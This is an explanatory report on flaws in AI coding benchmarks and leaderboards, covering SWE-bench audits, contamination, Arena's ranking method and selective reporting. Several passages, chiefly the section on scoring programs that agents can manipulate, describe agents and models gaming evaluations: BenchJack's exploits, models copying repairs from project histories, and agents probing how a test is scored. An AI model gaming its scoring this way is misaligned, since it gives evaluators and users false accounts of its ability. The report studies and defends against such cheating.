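- regression tests, which passed both before and after the change, and check that the model has not broken anything else

The model gets credit only if every test passes.

SWE-bench's design saves work because the software projects supply both the problems and the tests. But the developers wrote those tests to check one particular change they already knew in detail, not every possible repair. Some correct repairs failed the tests, some issues were too vague to act on, and some tests failed only on certain operating systems or versions of Python. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software experts independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500.

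### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on the 500 tasks had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every fault they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that the task left open, in 18.8% they checked for features that the task did not mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

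One of the faulty tasks comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. A user filed an issue complaining that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers record what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name. If a model writes code that reads the type hints and draws the diagrams correctly but gives its function another name, the import fails and the tests stop before checking any diagrams. The issue never mentions `get_annotation`, so a model can pass only by guessing the name or remembering it.

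A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has the opposite mismatch. The developers fixed three bugs in one function with a single change. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the bug described and still failed the tests.

The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, about 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of it.

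OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the reference repair or the exact wording of certain tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. These transcripts are strong evidence that the tasks had leaked into training data, but they don't measure how much the leak raised anyone's score. Leaks help more when tests are too strict. A good programmer who has never seen the Pylint repair will probably fail that task, while a weaker one who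 remembers the function's name may pass.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its 731 public tasks, in four programming languages, also come from the histories of real projects. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of Pro as well. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process labelled 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and labelled 249 (34.1% of the total) as broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation.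 The engineers saw only flagged tasks, so they could not catch faults the filter had missed in the other 445.

The engineers found overly strict tests, instructions that were misleading or left out requirements, and tests that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed them exactly would fail.

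If 30% of tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that the tests were too weak to catch, and others may be lucky guesses or copied answers.

OpenAI competes on the tests it judges, and it stood to gain from Pro's disappearance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had given OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, 31 points on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the firm's other tests. When the firm replaced Pro with a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, Codex's combined score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8. OpenAI had also chosen which Verified tasks to audit by looking at its own model's failures, so the audit was most likely to find faults that had lowered OpenAI's score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*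 (Ganhotra, 2026) also criticizes OpenAI for publishing its findings about the two benchmarks without the labels for each task. Without those labels, rivals cannot exclude the rejected tasks and recalculate the scores.

Two other organizations also found problems with Pro. Artificial Analysis dropped it in June, a month before OpenAI's audit, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also found models looking up existing repairs, and published a patched version of the benchmark that blocks the routes it knew about. Its tests also showed that the tools around a model can reverse a ranking even if every task is sound. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS ran every model with the same simple terminal tool, and Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5%. The scores that the two developers had reported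 themselves put GPT-5.4 ahead, by 57.7% to 53.4%.

### How faulty tasks change scores and rankings

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 30 are broken. Model A can solve 90% of sound tasks and model B can solve 80%. If b is the share of broken tasks, a is a model's success rate on the sound ones and p is its pass rate on the broken ones, then

score = (1 − b) × a + b × p

The effect on the leaderboard depends entirely on p.

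| The 30 broken tasks | Model A | Model B | A's lead | A perfect programmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None are broken after all | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 100% |
| Tests reject all correct work | 63% | 56% | 7 points | 70% |
| Tests accept any attempt | 93% | 86% | 7 points | 100% |
| Tests reject correct work, but B remembers half the reference repairs | 63% | 71% | −8 points | 70% |

Overly strict tests lower both scores and cap them at a level that can be mistaken for the limit of the models' ability. Tests that accept anything raise both scores, and even a model that cannot program would score 30%. In both cases A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 7, but A still ranks above B. The benchmark then separates A from B exactly as well as the 70 sound tasks would alone.

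The models' ranking can change when they pass the broken tasks at different rates. In the last row, B overtakes A with no improvement in programming, because it has memorized 15 repairs. A model that is better at guessing the original developers' function names would gain in the same way. Real benchmarks mix all these faults, so nobody can correct a published score by adding 30 points or dividing by 0.7.

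### Error rates in other benchmarks

Software tests are complicated, but auditors have also found many faults in exam questions with short answers.

| Benchmark | What the auditors checked | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | A re-annotation of questions | 6.5% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 350 problems | 42% |
| BIXBench, analysis of biological data | 50 tasks | 34% |
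| Theorems translated for a proof checker | 50 statements | 22% |

The FrontierMath figure comes from a 2026 review by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark. According to the summary in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted check flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers checked them, Epoch revised 135 problems and removed 12.

Such errors can hide that a benchmark is nearly saturated. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. After their corrections, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and that of Claude Fable 5 from 47.0% to 75.7%. The corrections also widened GPT-5.6 Sol's lead from 0.3 to 3 percentage points.

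Scoring code can also contain errors. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can work out medical scores and doses from a patient's details, and takes its correct answers from programmed calculators. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, found more than 20 mistakes in those calculators. One calculator used a conversion factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches, an opioid treatment, where current American guidance gives 2.4, so a model that applied the current factor would have been marked wrong.

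A perfect scoring program does not help if people give it the wrong problem. A proof checker can establish with near certainty that a proof follows from its assumptions, but somebody must first translate the theorem into the checker's language. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 published theorems and reviewed the results by hand. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven more cases, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team corrected the statements before releasing them. Maintainers of a larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements had accepted 511 such corrections by October 2026.

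### Automated audits of tasks

Human audits are slow, and those in the table cover only a few benchmarks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues covered more in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) by having an AI agent read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent compared each task's instructions with the tests or answer key and with the computing environment, and had to cite files that supported any complaint. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of tasks and a minor one in another 15.1%. Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%). The rates were about three times as high in medicine (41.5%) and in safety and alignment (42.2%), where scoring more often depends on models acting as judges or on long lists of criteria.

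The AI auditor made mistakes too. When people reviewed 56 of its major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% held across all fields, the share of tasks with a major fault would be closer to 19% than 26%. The auditor also missed 7 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line work, had identified independently.

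Wang, Bianchi and colleagues then recalculated two public leaderboards without the flagged tasks. Average scores rose by about 10% on both. This rise is weak evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing any set of difficult tasks would have the same effect. The rankings are more informative. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems stayed in place, while others in the top 15 moved by up to eight places, though only two percentage points had separated fifth place from fifteenth. When the team removed only the tasks with major faults, most systems moved by no more than two places. Terminal-Bench 2 kept the same leader, with larger movements below it.

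These results suggest that faulty tasks distort absolute scores far more than they distort clear differences in rank. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a project that builds coding benchmarks automatically and uses a model to judge agents' work, reports a similar result. Replacing the judge with one from another developer raised scores by about 11.5 points but did not change the agents' ranking. A deliberately bad judge, which read only each agent's own account of its work, gave nearly all the agents close to full marks but still ranked them in the same order.

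### Passing solutions that do not do the task

Audits that start from failures, as OpenAI's audit of Verified did, cannot find wrong answers that the scoring program accepted. To look for those, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. Their method works in four steps:

1. An AI agent breaks the task's instructions into separate requirements and looks for ones that the attempt may have missed.
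2. It writes a new test for each suspected failure.
3. It keeps the test only if the reference solution passes and the attempt fails.
4. A second agent checks that the instructions really call for what the test demands.

The third step guards against mistaken tests, and the fourth against tests that, like the Pylint test, fail a model for solving the problem in its own way. In one case the task was to let programmers assign new values to selected positions in a list. The attempt passed the official tests, which took the new values from a separate list, but failed when they came from the list it was changing.

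| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Share that broke a requirement | Pass rate before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

Overall, 34.4% of passing attempts broke a requirement, but that average mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied nearly two-thirds of the passing attempts. Artificial Analysis chose DeepSWE to replace Pro. DeepSWE's tasks and tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of borrowed tests, yet its passing attempts broke requirements more often than Pro's did. Writing new tests may remove arbitrary demands for function names without covering every requirement in a long set of instructions.

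How serious these failures are depends on the standard. Yao and colleagues count a rare case that the model overlooked the same as a missing feature, although human programmers overlook such cases too. They had no human panel judge which failures users would mind. Project maintainers apply an even stricter standard, and would reject about half of the test-passing changes that METR (2026), an independent evaluator, studied.

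The two kinds of correction changed SWE-bench Verified scores in opposite directions. Removing tasks with major faults raised the leading systems' scores by about five points, while rejecting incomplete repairs lowered the score of the one model tested by six points. The studies used different models, so one effect cannot be subtracted from the other. Knowing that the benchmark is faulty is therefore not enough to tell whether its scores are too high or too low.

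### Scoring programs that agents can manipulate

A language model that answers an exam question can only get it right or wrong, but an agent acts over many steps and can run programs, so it may also be able to interfere with the scoring. This breaks the condition that entrants cannot influence their own scores.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker called BenchJack. It studied how ten popular agent benchmarks computed their scores and looked for ways to get the highest score on each without doing any of the tasks. It had to enter through the official route and use only information and actions available to an ordinary entrant. It found 219 flaws, produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks, and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench.

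Two design mistakes caused most of the problems. Some benchmarks let the agent work in the environment where the scoring program later runs, and some rely on results that the agent could have altered. Either mistake can open every task in a benchmark to cheating, unlike a badly worded question, which affects only one task.

The experiment measures what an entrant could do, but most leaderboard entrants probably did not do it. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a real case in which developers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench for a coding model, although about a quarter of its correct answers came from looking up the repair in the project's history. Agents may also investigate the scoring without being told to. The OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026 seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to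 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by researchers from METR and the safety group Redwood Research.

The BenchJack paper also reports an attempt to repair the benchmarks. An AI agent patched the flaws and BenchJack attacked again, for up to three rounds. On four benchmarks with sound basic designs, the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and on two of them it reached zero. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a patch stopped the original exploit but BenchJack soon found another. Fixing these benchmarks would require a redesign that separates the agent from the scoring program. Even where the share reached zero, a more capable attacker might still succeed.

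Organisers can also look for cheating after the runs are finished. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, used AI reviewers to read every run on its leaderboard, followed by a manual check of each suspected exploit. It counted an attempt, successful or not, only if the agent's commands showed that it was trying to cheat, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal. It published these cases and 11 borderline ones it did not count, so readers can judge the decisions for themselves.

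### Cheaper audits and open tests

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that these faults came to light because the tests were open to inspection, and that such faults are getting easier to find. OpenAI itself says that its models can now compare instructions, tests and failed attempts at a scale that was once too expensive. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports using five AI models to audit 50 complex biology tasks for less than $15. It also reports 12 defects, all confirmed by the benchmark's creators, in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review. In one, the instructions required drugs to be listed in a chemical notation while the scoring program searched for their ordinary names, a mismatch that an expert who knows what the task is supposed to mean can easily overlook.

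Checking whether a solution is really correct still costs more. Yao and colleagues developed a cheaper version of their audit that examines a few attempts per task and reuses the resulting tests on the others. It cost about $4,000 for three benchmarks and found 72% of the failures the full audit had found. But the full audit confirmed only about half of the failures it reported, mostly because vague instructions left room for disagreement.

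An audit can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a check of whether small changes in question format altered models' scores. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the auditors' software appeared to change nearly every question, but the scoring program built its questions separately, so none of the changes reached it. An auditor who relied on the first result would have concluded that formatting made no difference, even though the models were never given the reformatted questions.

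Some faults take little effort to catch before release. For each of the 100 coding tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark published in November 2026, Pigott (2026) confirmed that the reference solution earned full marks and that both the untouched code and a change with no effect earned nothing. Nearly half the tasks also came with alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions that the scoring program had to classify correctly. Checking an alternative solution would have exposed the fault in the Pylint task, because the reference solution passes that task's test.

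Repairing a benchmark after release, like refreshing its questions, makes old and new scores harder to compare. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a plan to maintain Terminal-Bench like a program with successive versions. Under this plan, if a repair makes a task easier or harder, the maintainers record the change rather than adjust the task to restore its old pass rate.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", meaning that every published score should come with the results of such checks. The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test but did not describe how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Even Pigott released only 24 of the 100 tasks with their scoring programs, to limit contamination, so outsiders cannot audit the rest.

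## How public leaderboards behave and who relies on them

Chatbot Arena is the most cited leaderboard for language models. Visitors type any question they like, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the organisers turn the votes into a ranking. Auditors therefore have no answer key or tests to compare with the questions, as they would for a benchmark. University researchers opened the site in 2023, and it later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Nobody can memorise answers to questions that visitors have yet to ask, so Arena should suffer less from contamination than a fixed test. But developers can still affect their position through how many models they enter, what data they collect and which results they publish.

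### How votes become a ranking

Arena's software picks two models and shows a visitor their answers side by side. The visitor may continue the conversation before choosing one answer, calling a tie or rejecting both, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's voters. The models' names appear only after the vote, so a developer's reputation cannot sway it.

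A model's share of wins would be a misleading score, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sports. It gives each model i a positive strength sᵢ, and the chance that voters prefer model i to model j is:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose voters prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C two times out of three. A then has three times B's strength and B has twice C's, so A has six times C's. The formula gives A a 6/7 chance of beating C, or about 86%, even if the two never meet. Arena publishes strengths on a point scale where a tenfold difference equals 400 points, so A leads B by 191 points and C by 311. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that score higher and whose margins of error do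 not overlap with its own, so several models often share a rank.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who built the site, found in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that after the first 240,000 votes, ordinary voters mostly agreed with expert raters. The votes still depend on who takes part and what they ask. Jung, Lee and colleagues analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025 in *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026). About 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time on those prompts. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data.

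Jung and colleagues also used two AI models to check answers to mathematics questions. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still preferred one of them in 56% of cases, so many votes depended on something other than correctness.

The prediction about A and C also assumes that the mix of questions stays the same, but Arena's mix changes. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that Arena has withdrawn keeps a score based on the old mix.

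### Choosing the best of many private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They combined records of about two million votes with leaderboard snapshots, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

Arena leaves tests of unreleased models out of the data it publishes. To find them, the team used a script from January to March 2025 to collect 5,864 battles and ask the anonymous models who they were. On the main leaderboard, 27 unreleased models identified themselves as Meta's, 10 as Google's and 7 as Amazon's. The image-understanding leaderboard had another 16 from Meta. The team found none from a university. Models can be wrong about their own origin, so these counts are estimates, but private testing was clearly common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*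 reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside just over 400 public ones.

A developer that tests several variants can release the one with the highest score, and the public never sees the others. This raises the expected score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant is exactly as strong as its average opponent and receives 1,000 votes. Its share of wins has a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, which is about 11 points on Arena's scale. If the developer publishes the highest of N scores, then

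expected published score = true score + 11 × m(N)

where m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Equal variants tested | m(N) | Expected gain with 1,000 votes each | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
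| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A gain of 22 points is a small difference in quality, since it raises a model's apparent chance of winning an even match from 50% to 53%, but it can move the model several places in the ranking. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

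Developers gain more from testing variants that really differ in quality, because they can select for quality as well as luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The size of the gain depends almost entirely on how much the variants are assumed to differ, which the team could not measure without access to the private scores.

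Selection also caused trouble in a case whose facts are undisputed. In April 2025 Meta announced a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the version on Arena was not the downloadable one. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version and promised to change its rules.

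### Unequal access to prompts and votes

Testing private variants also gives developers more data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt the model receives, but if another company hosts the model, the developer could ask Arena for only 20% of the model's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

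Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training data from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with a Llama model's on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

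| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the score on MMLU's multiple-choice exams fell slightly. This is a case of training on the test task. The copies may well have become better at answering Arena's visitors, but the experiment provides no evidence that they gained knowledge.

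The experiment shows what a developer could gain from the data, and the survey of private models shows who had the opportunity, but neither establishes what Meta, Google or OpenAI did, or why. Singh and colleagues write of "apparent willful participation" in gaming the scores, but developers usually finish a project with several candidate versions and have to choose one. The evidence would look the same whether a company was honestly using Arena to make that choice or trying to exploit it.

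Singh and colleagues' other observations have the same problem. Developers that enter more models and take part in more battles tend to have higher scores, but strong laboratories also release more models, and Arena deliberately shows leading models more often. In November 2024 Google took first place, lost it to OpenAI six days later and regained it the next day. Singh and colleagues reasonably suspect that Google had several variants ready, although the timing alone is not proof. To measure how private testing affects the rankings, Arena would have to grant it to some developers at random, or at least publish the scores of unreleased variants.

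### Arena's reply

In its published reply, Arena disputed seven points.

- **The 100-point gain.** Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. Its own analysis put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the simple calculation above.
- **Lasting bias.** Arena argued that new votes after release soon remove the effect of luck, and that any other gain comes from a better model. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.
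- **Identical copies.** The two copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores did not really disagree.
- **Favoured developers.** Any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for. Cohere had tested nine in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.
- **A secret policy.** Arena said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024.
- **Open models' share of the data.** Singh and colleagues had put this at under 9%, and Arena gave 40.9%.
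- **The 112% gain.** ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result does not apply to Arena's human votes.

Arena is right about the simulation, and the last point fairly limits what the training experiment shows. The dispute about open models is mostly over the definition of "open". Singh and colleagues' low figure covers only models whose developers also publish training code or data. Adding the 29.7% for models whose developers release only the weights brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

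The reply about identical copies misses the purpose of the test. Overlapping margins of error mean that the gap between the copies' scores was probably luck, and a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits that luck. The reply about access shows that the rules were formally equal, but not why some developers used private testing so much more than others. Singh and colleagues suspect that many developers did not know it was possible.

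In reply to Arena, Willison also argued that letting companies enter dozens of models and keep all but one of the scores private encourages them to game the ranking and withholds useful information about how consistently they build good models. Fresh votes do not fix this, because they correct only the released model's score and the other scores stay private.

### Changes to Arena's rules

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's April 2026 rules, set out in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), include some of them.

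| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive the scores of unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private variants | Developers may test several, limited only by Arena's capacity |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | Arena may retire outdated or outclassed models, with no quotas |
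| Show models in the battles that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The main change to private testing is that, since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release. Arena removes the mark once enough new votes arrive. If luck added 22 points to a variant's score over 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes after release would cut the expected excess to about 7 points. Developers must also confirm in writing that a model they offer early on Arena is the one they will release, which addresses the Llama 4 problem.

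Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records many smaller fixes. In July 2025 Arena tightened its filters for repeated prompts and for conversations in which visitors tried to identify a model. It also adopted an improved scheme that gives less weight to battles between models that appear often. Arena says its scores are now unbiased however often it shows each model. Reweighting can correct for uneven numbers of votes, but not for the lack of votes on new kinds of question for models Arena no longer shows.

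In May 2026 Arena started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry calculation.

Arena also uses measures other than votes. Its leaderboard for agents, opened in June 2026, scores signs of success in real sessions, such as whether users download the files an agent produces. Its steerability score originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so models earned no credit for being right the first time and had more chances to earn it when they made more mistakes. Arena changed the formula in September. The choice of what to count can evidently distort a ranking even when developers don't try to game it.

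### Benchmarks that no longer separate the leaders

A live leaderboard can keep receiving harder questions, but a fixed test becomes less useful as models improve. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured this decline in 60 text benchmarks, chosen mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable.

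To measure it, they take the scores of the first- and fifth-placed models, s₁ and s₅, and calculate:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. An index of 0.7 or more, which the study calls high or very high, means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) no longer separate the leading models reliably.

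That share depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. Because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, they treat a test of n items as if it had only √n. Suppose the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on 10,000 items. With an effective size of 100 items, the index is 0.78 and the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000, the gap is almost five standard errors and the index is practically zero. When the team used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

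Hiding the test items made no measurable difference to saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. There is also little reason to expect secrecy to prevent saturation, since it stops models from memorising answers but not from improving. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice did not help either.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. About 43% of those less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because having more items reduces the standard error used in the saturation formula.

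Saturation may be a good sign. If a test is sound and covers everything that matters about a task, models that all score near the top have learned the task. But the index can be the same when the test is too small, or when all the leading models are stuck at the same low score.

### From a few shared datasets to hundreds of benchmarks

Before language models, critics worried that researchers were using too few tests. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied which datasets machine learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Researchers working on a given task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, often borrowed from other tasks, and a few elite institutions had created most of the widely used ones. Researchers need to share some datasets to compare results, but this also means that any peculiarity of a popular dataset affects a lot of research.

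Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, use interviews and computational analysis to trace modern benchmarking to the American government's intervention of the late 1980s, the period of Wayne's programme. They argue that benchmarks prepared the way for deep learning by giving researchers a clear goal, letting newcomers contribute quickly and showing funders visible progress. But the system rewarded accuracy above all else, so researchers had little incentive to explore alternatives to ever larger neural networks or to work on problems such as explaining a model's decisions. This supports the suspicion, raised by Donoho's remarks on ImageNet, that a contest can speed up research while narrowing it. However, there is no history of AI without benchmarks to compare this one with, and cheaper computing would have favoured large neural networks in any case.

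Developers of language models now have too many tests to choose from. For *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Alibaba, collected 416 sets of test results from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They merged different versions of the same test and dropped tests with results for fewer than three models, which left 158 benchmarks. The AIME 2025 mathematics contest had scores for 61 of the models, Humanity's Last Exam for 56 and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 47, but GSM8K had scores for only 10.

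This freedom makes selective reporting easy. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests and their scores differ only by luck. Each will lead on about 10, so each developer can publish a table showing only the tests its own model won. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) list selective reporting among the main weaknesses of current practice and also promote their own testing platform.

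Developers may leave tests out of their reports for reasons other than hiding bad results. A company may omit GSM8K because every strong model now does well on it, or a coding test because its model is not meant for coding. Outsiders could tell the difference if developers announced in advance which tests they would run and then published all the results.

### Closed models and independent testers

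When the leading models are closed, only one of Donoho's three conditions for fast, reproducible research still holds, which is the public challenge. The developers do not share their training data or code, so nobody else can rebuild a winning model, find out which change improved it or search its training text for test questions. Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its votes, so outsiders can check the calculation, but they still learn very little about the models.

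Tests of closed models are also harder to repeat. A downloaded model stays the same, but a company can change or withdraw one that it offers online. Arena requires a newly launched model to remain available for only 30 days, so anyone who doubts a result may be unable to test the model after that.

Independent testers partly replace the neutral referee that the speech contests had. They can run every model with the same instructions and tools, and publish the results even if the developers dislike them. This can change the models' ranking, as it did when the Center for AI Safety retested models on SWE-bench Pro. Testers can also look for cheating, as Artificial Analysis did on the same benchmark.

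Buyers can use their results to see which closed model did better, but other researchers cannot build on them. Wohnig and colleagues point out that the owner of a private test also has sole control over which items to include and how to score them. Arena also shares conversations from private tests with the companies it ranks to help them improve their models.

### How practitioners use the scores

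For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against it. People in research, product development and policy all treated scores as a sign of how models compared, but they differed on whether a higher score was enough to act on. Academics generally considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress. People who built products or worked on policy often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, including some that their own organisations had designed for a specific task. They complained that the tests had unclear goals and did not resemble actual use.

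Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but they suggest that practitioners use benchmarks mainly to rank models. In the experiments on image classifiers, rankings were more reliable than absolute scores. A product team needs more than a ranking, because the best model available may still make too many mistakes to deploy, and the second best may cost a tenth as much.

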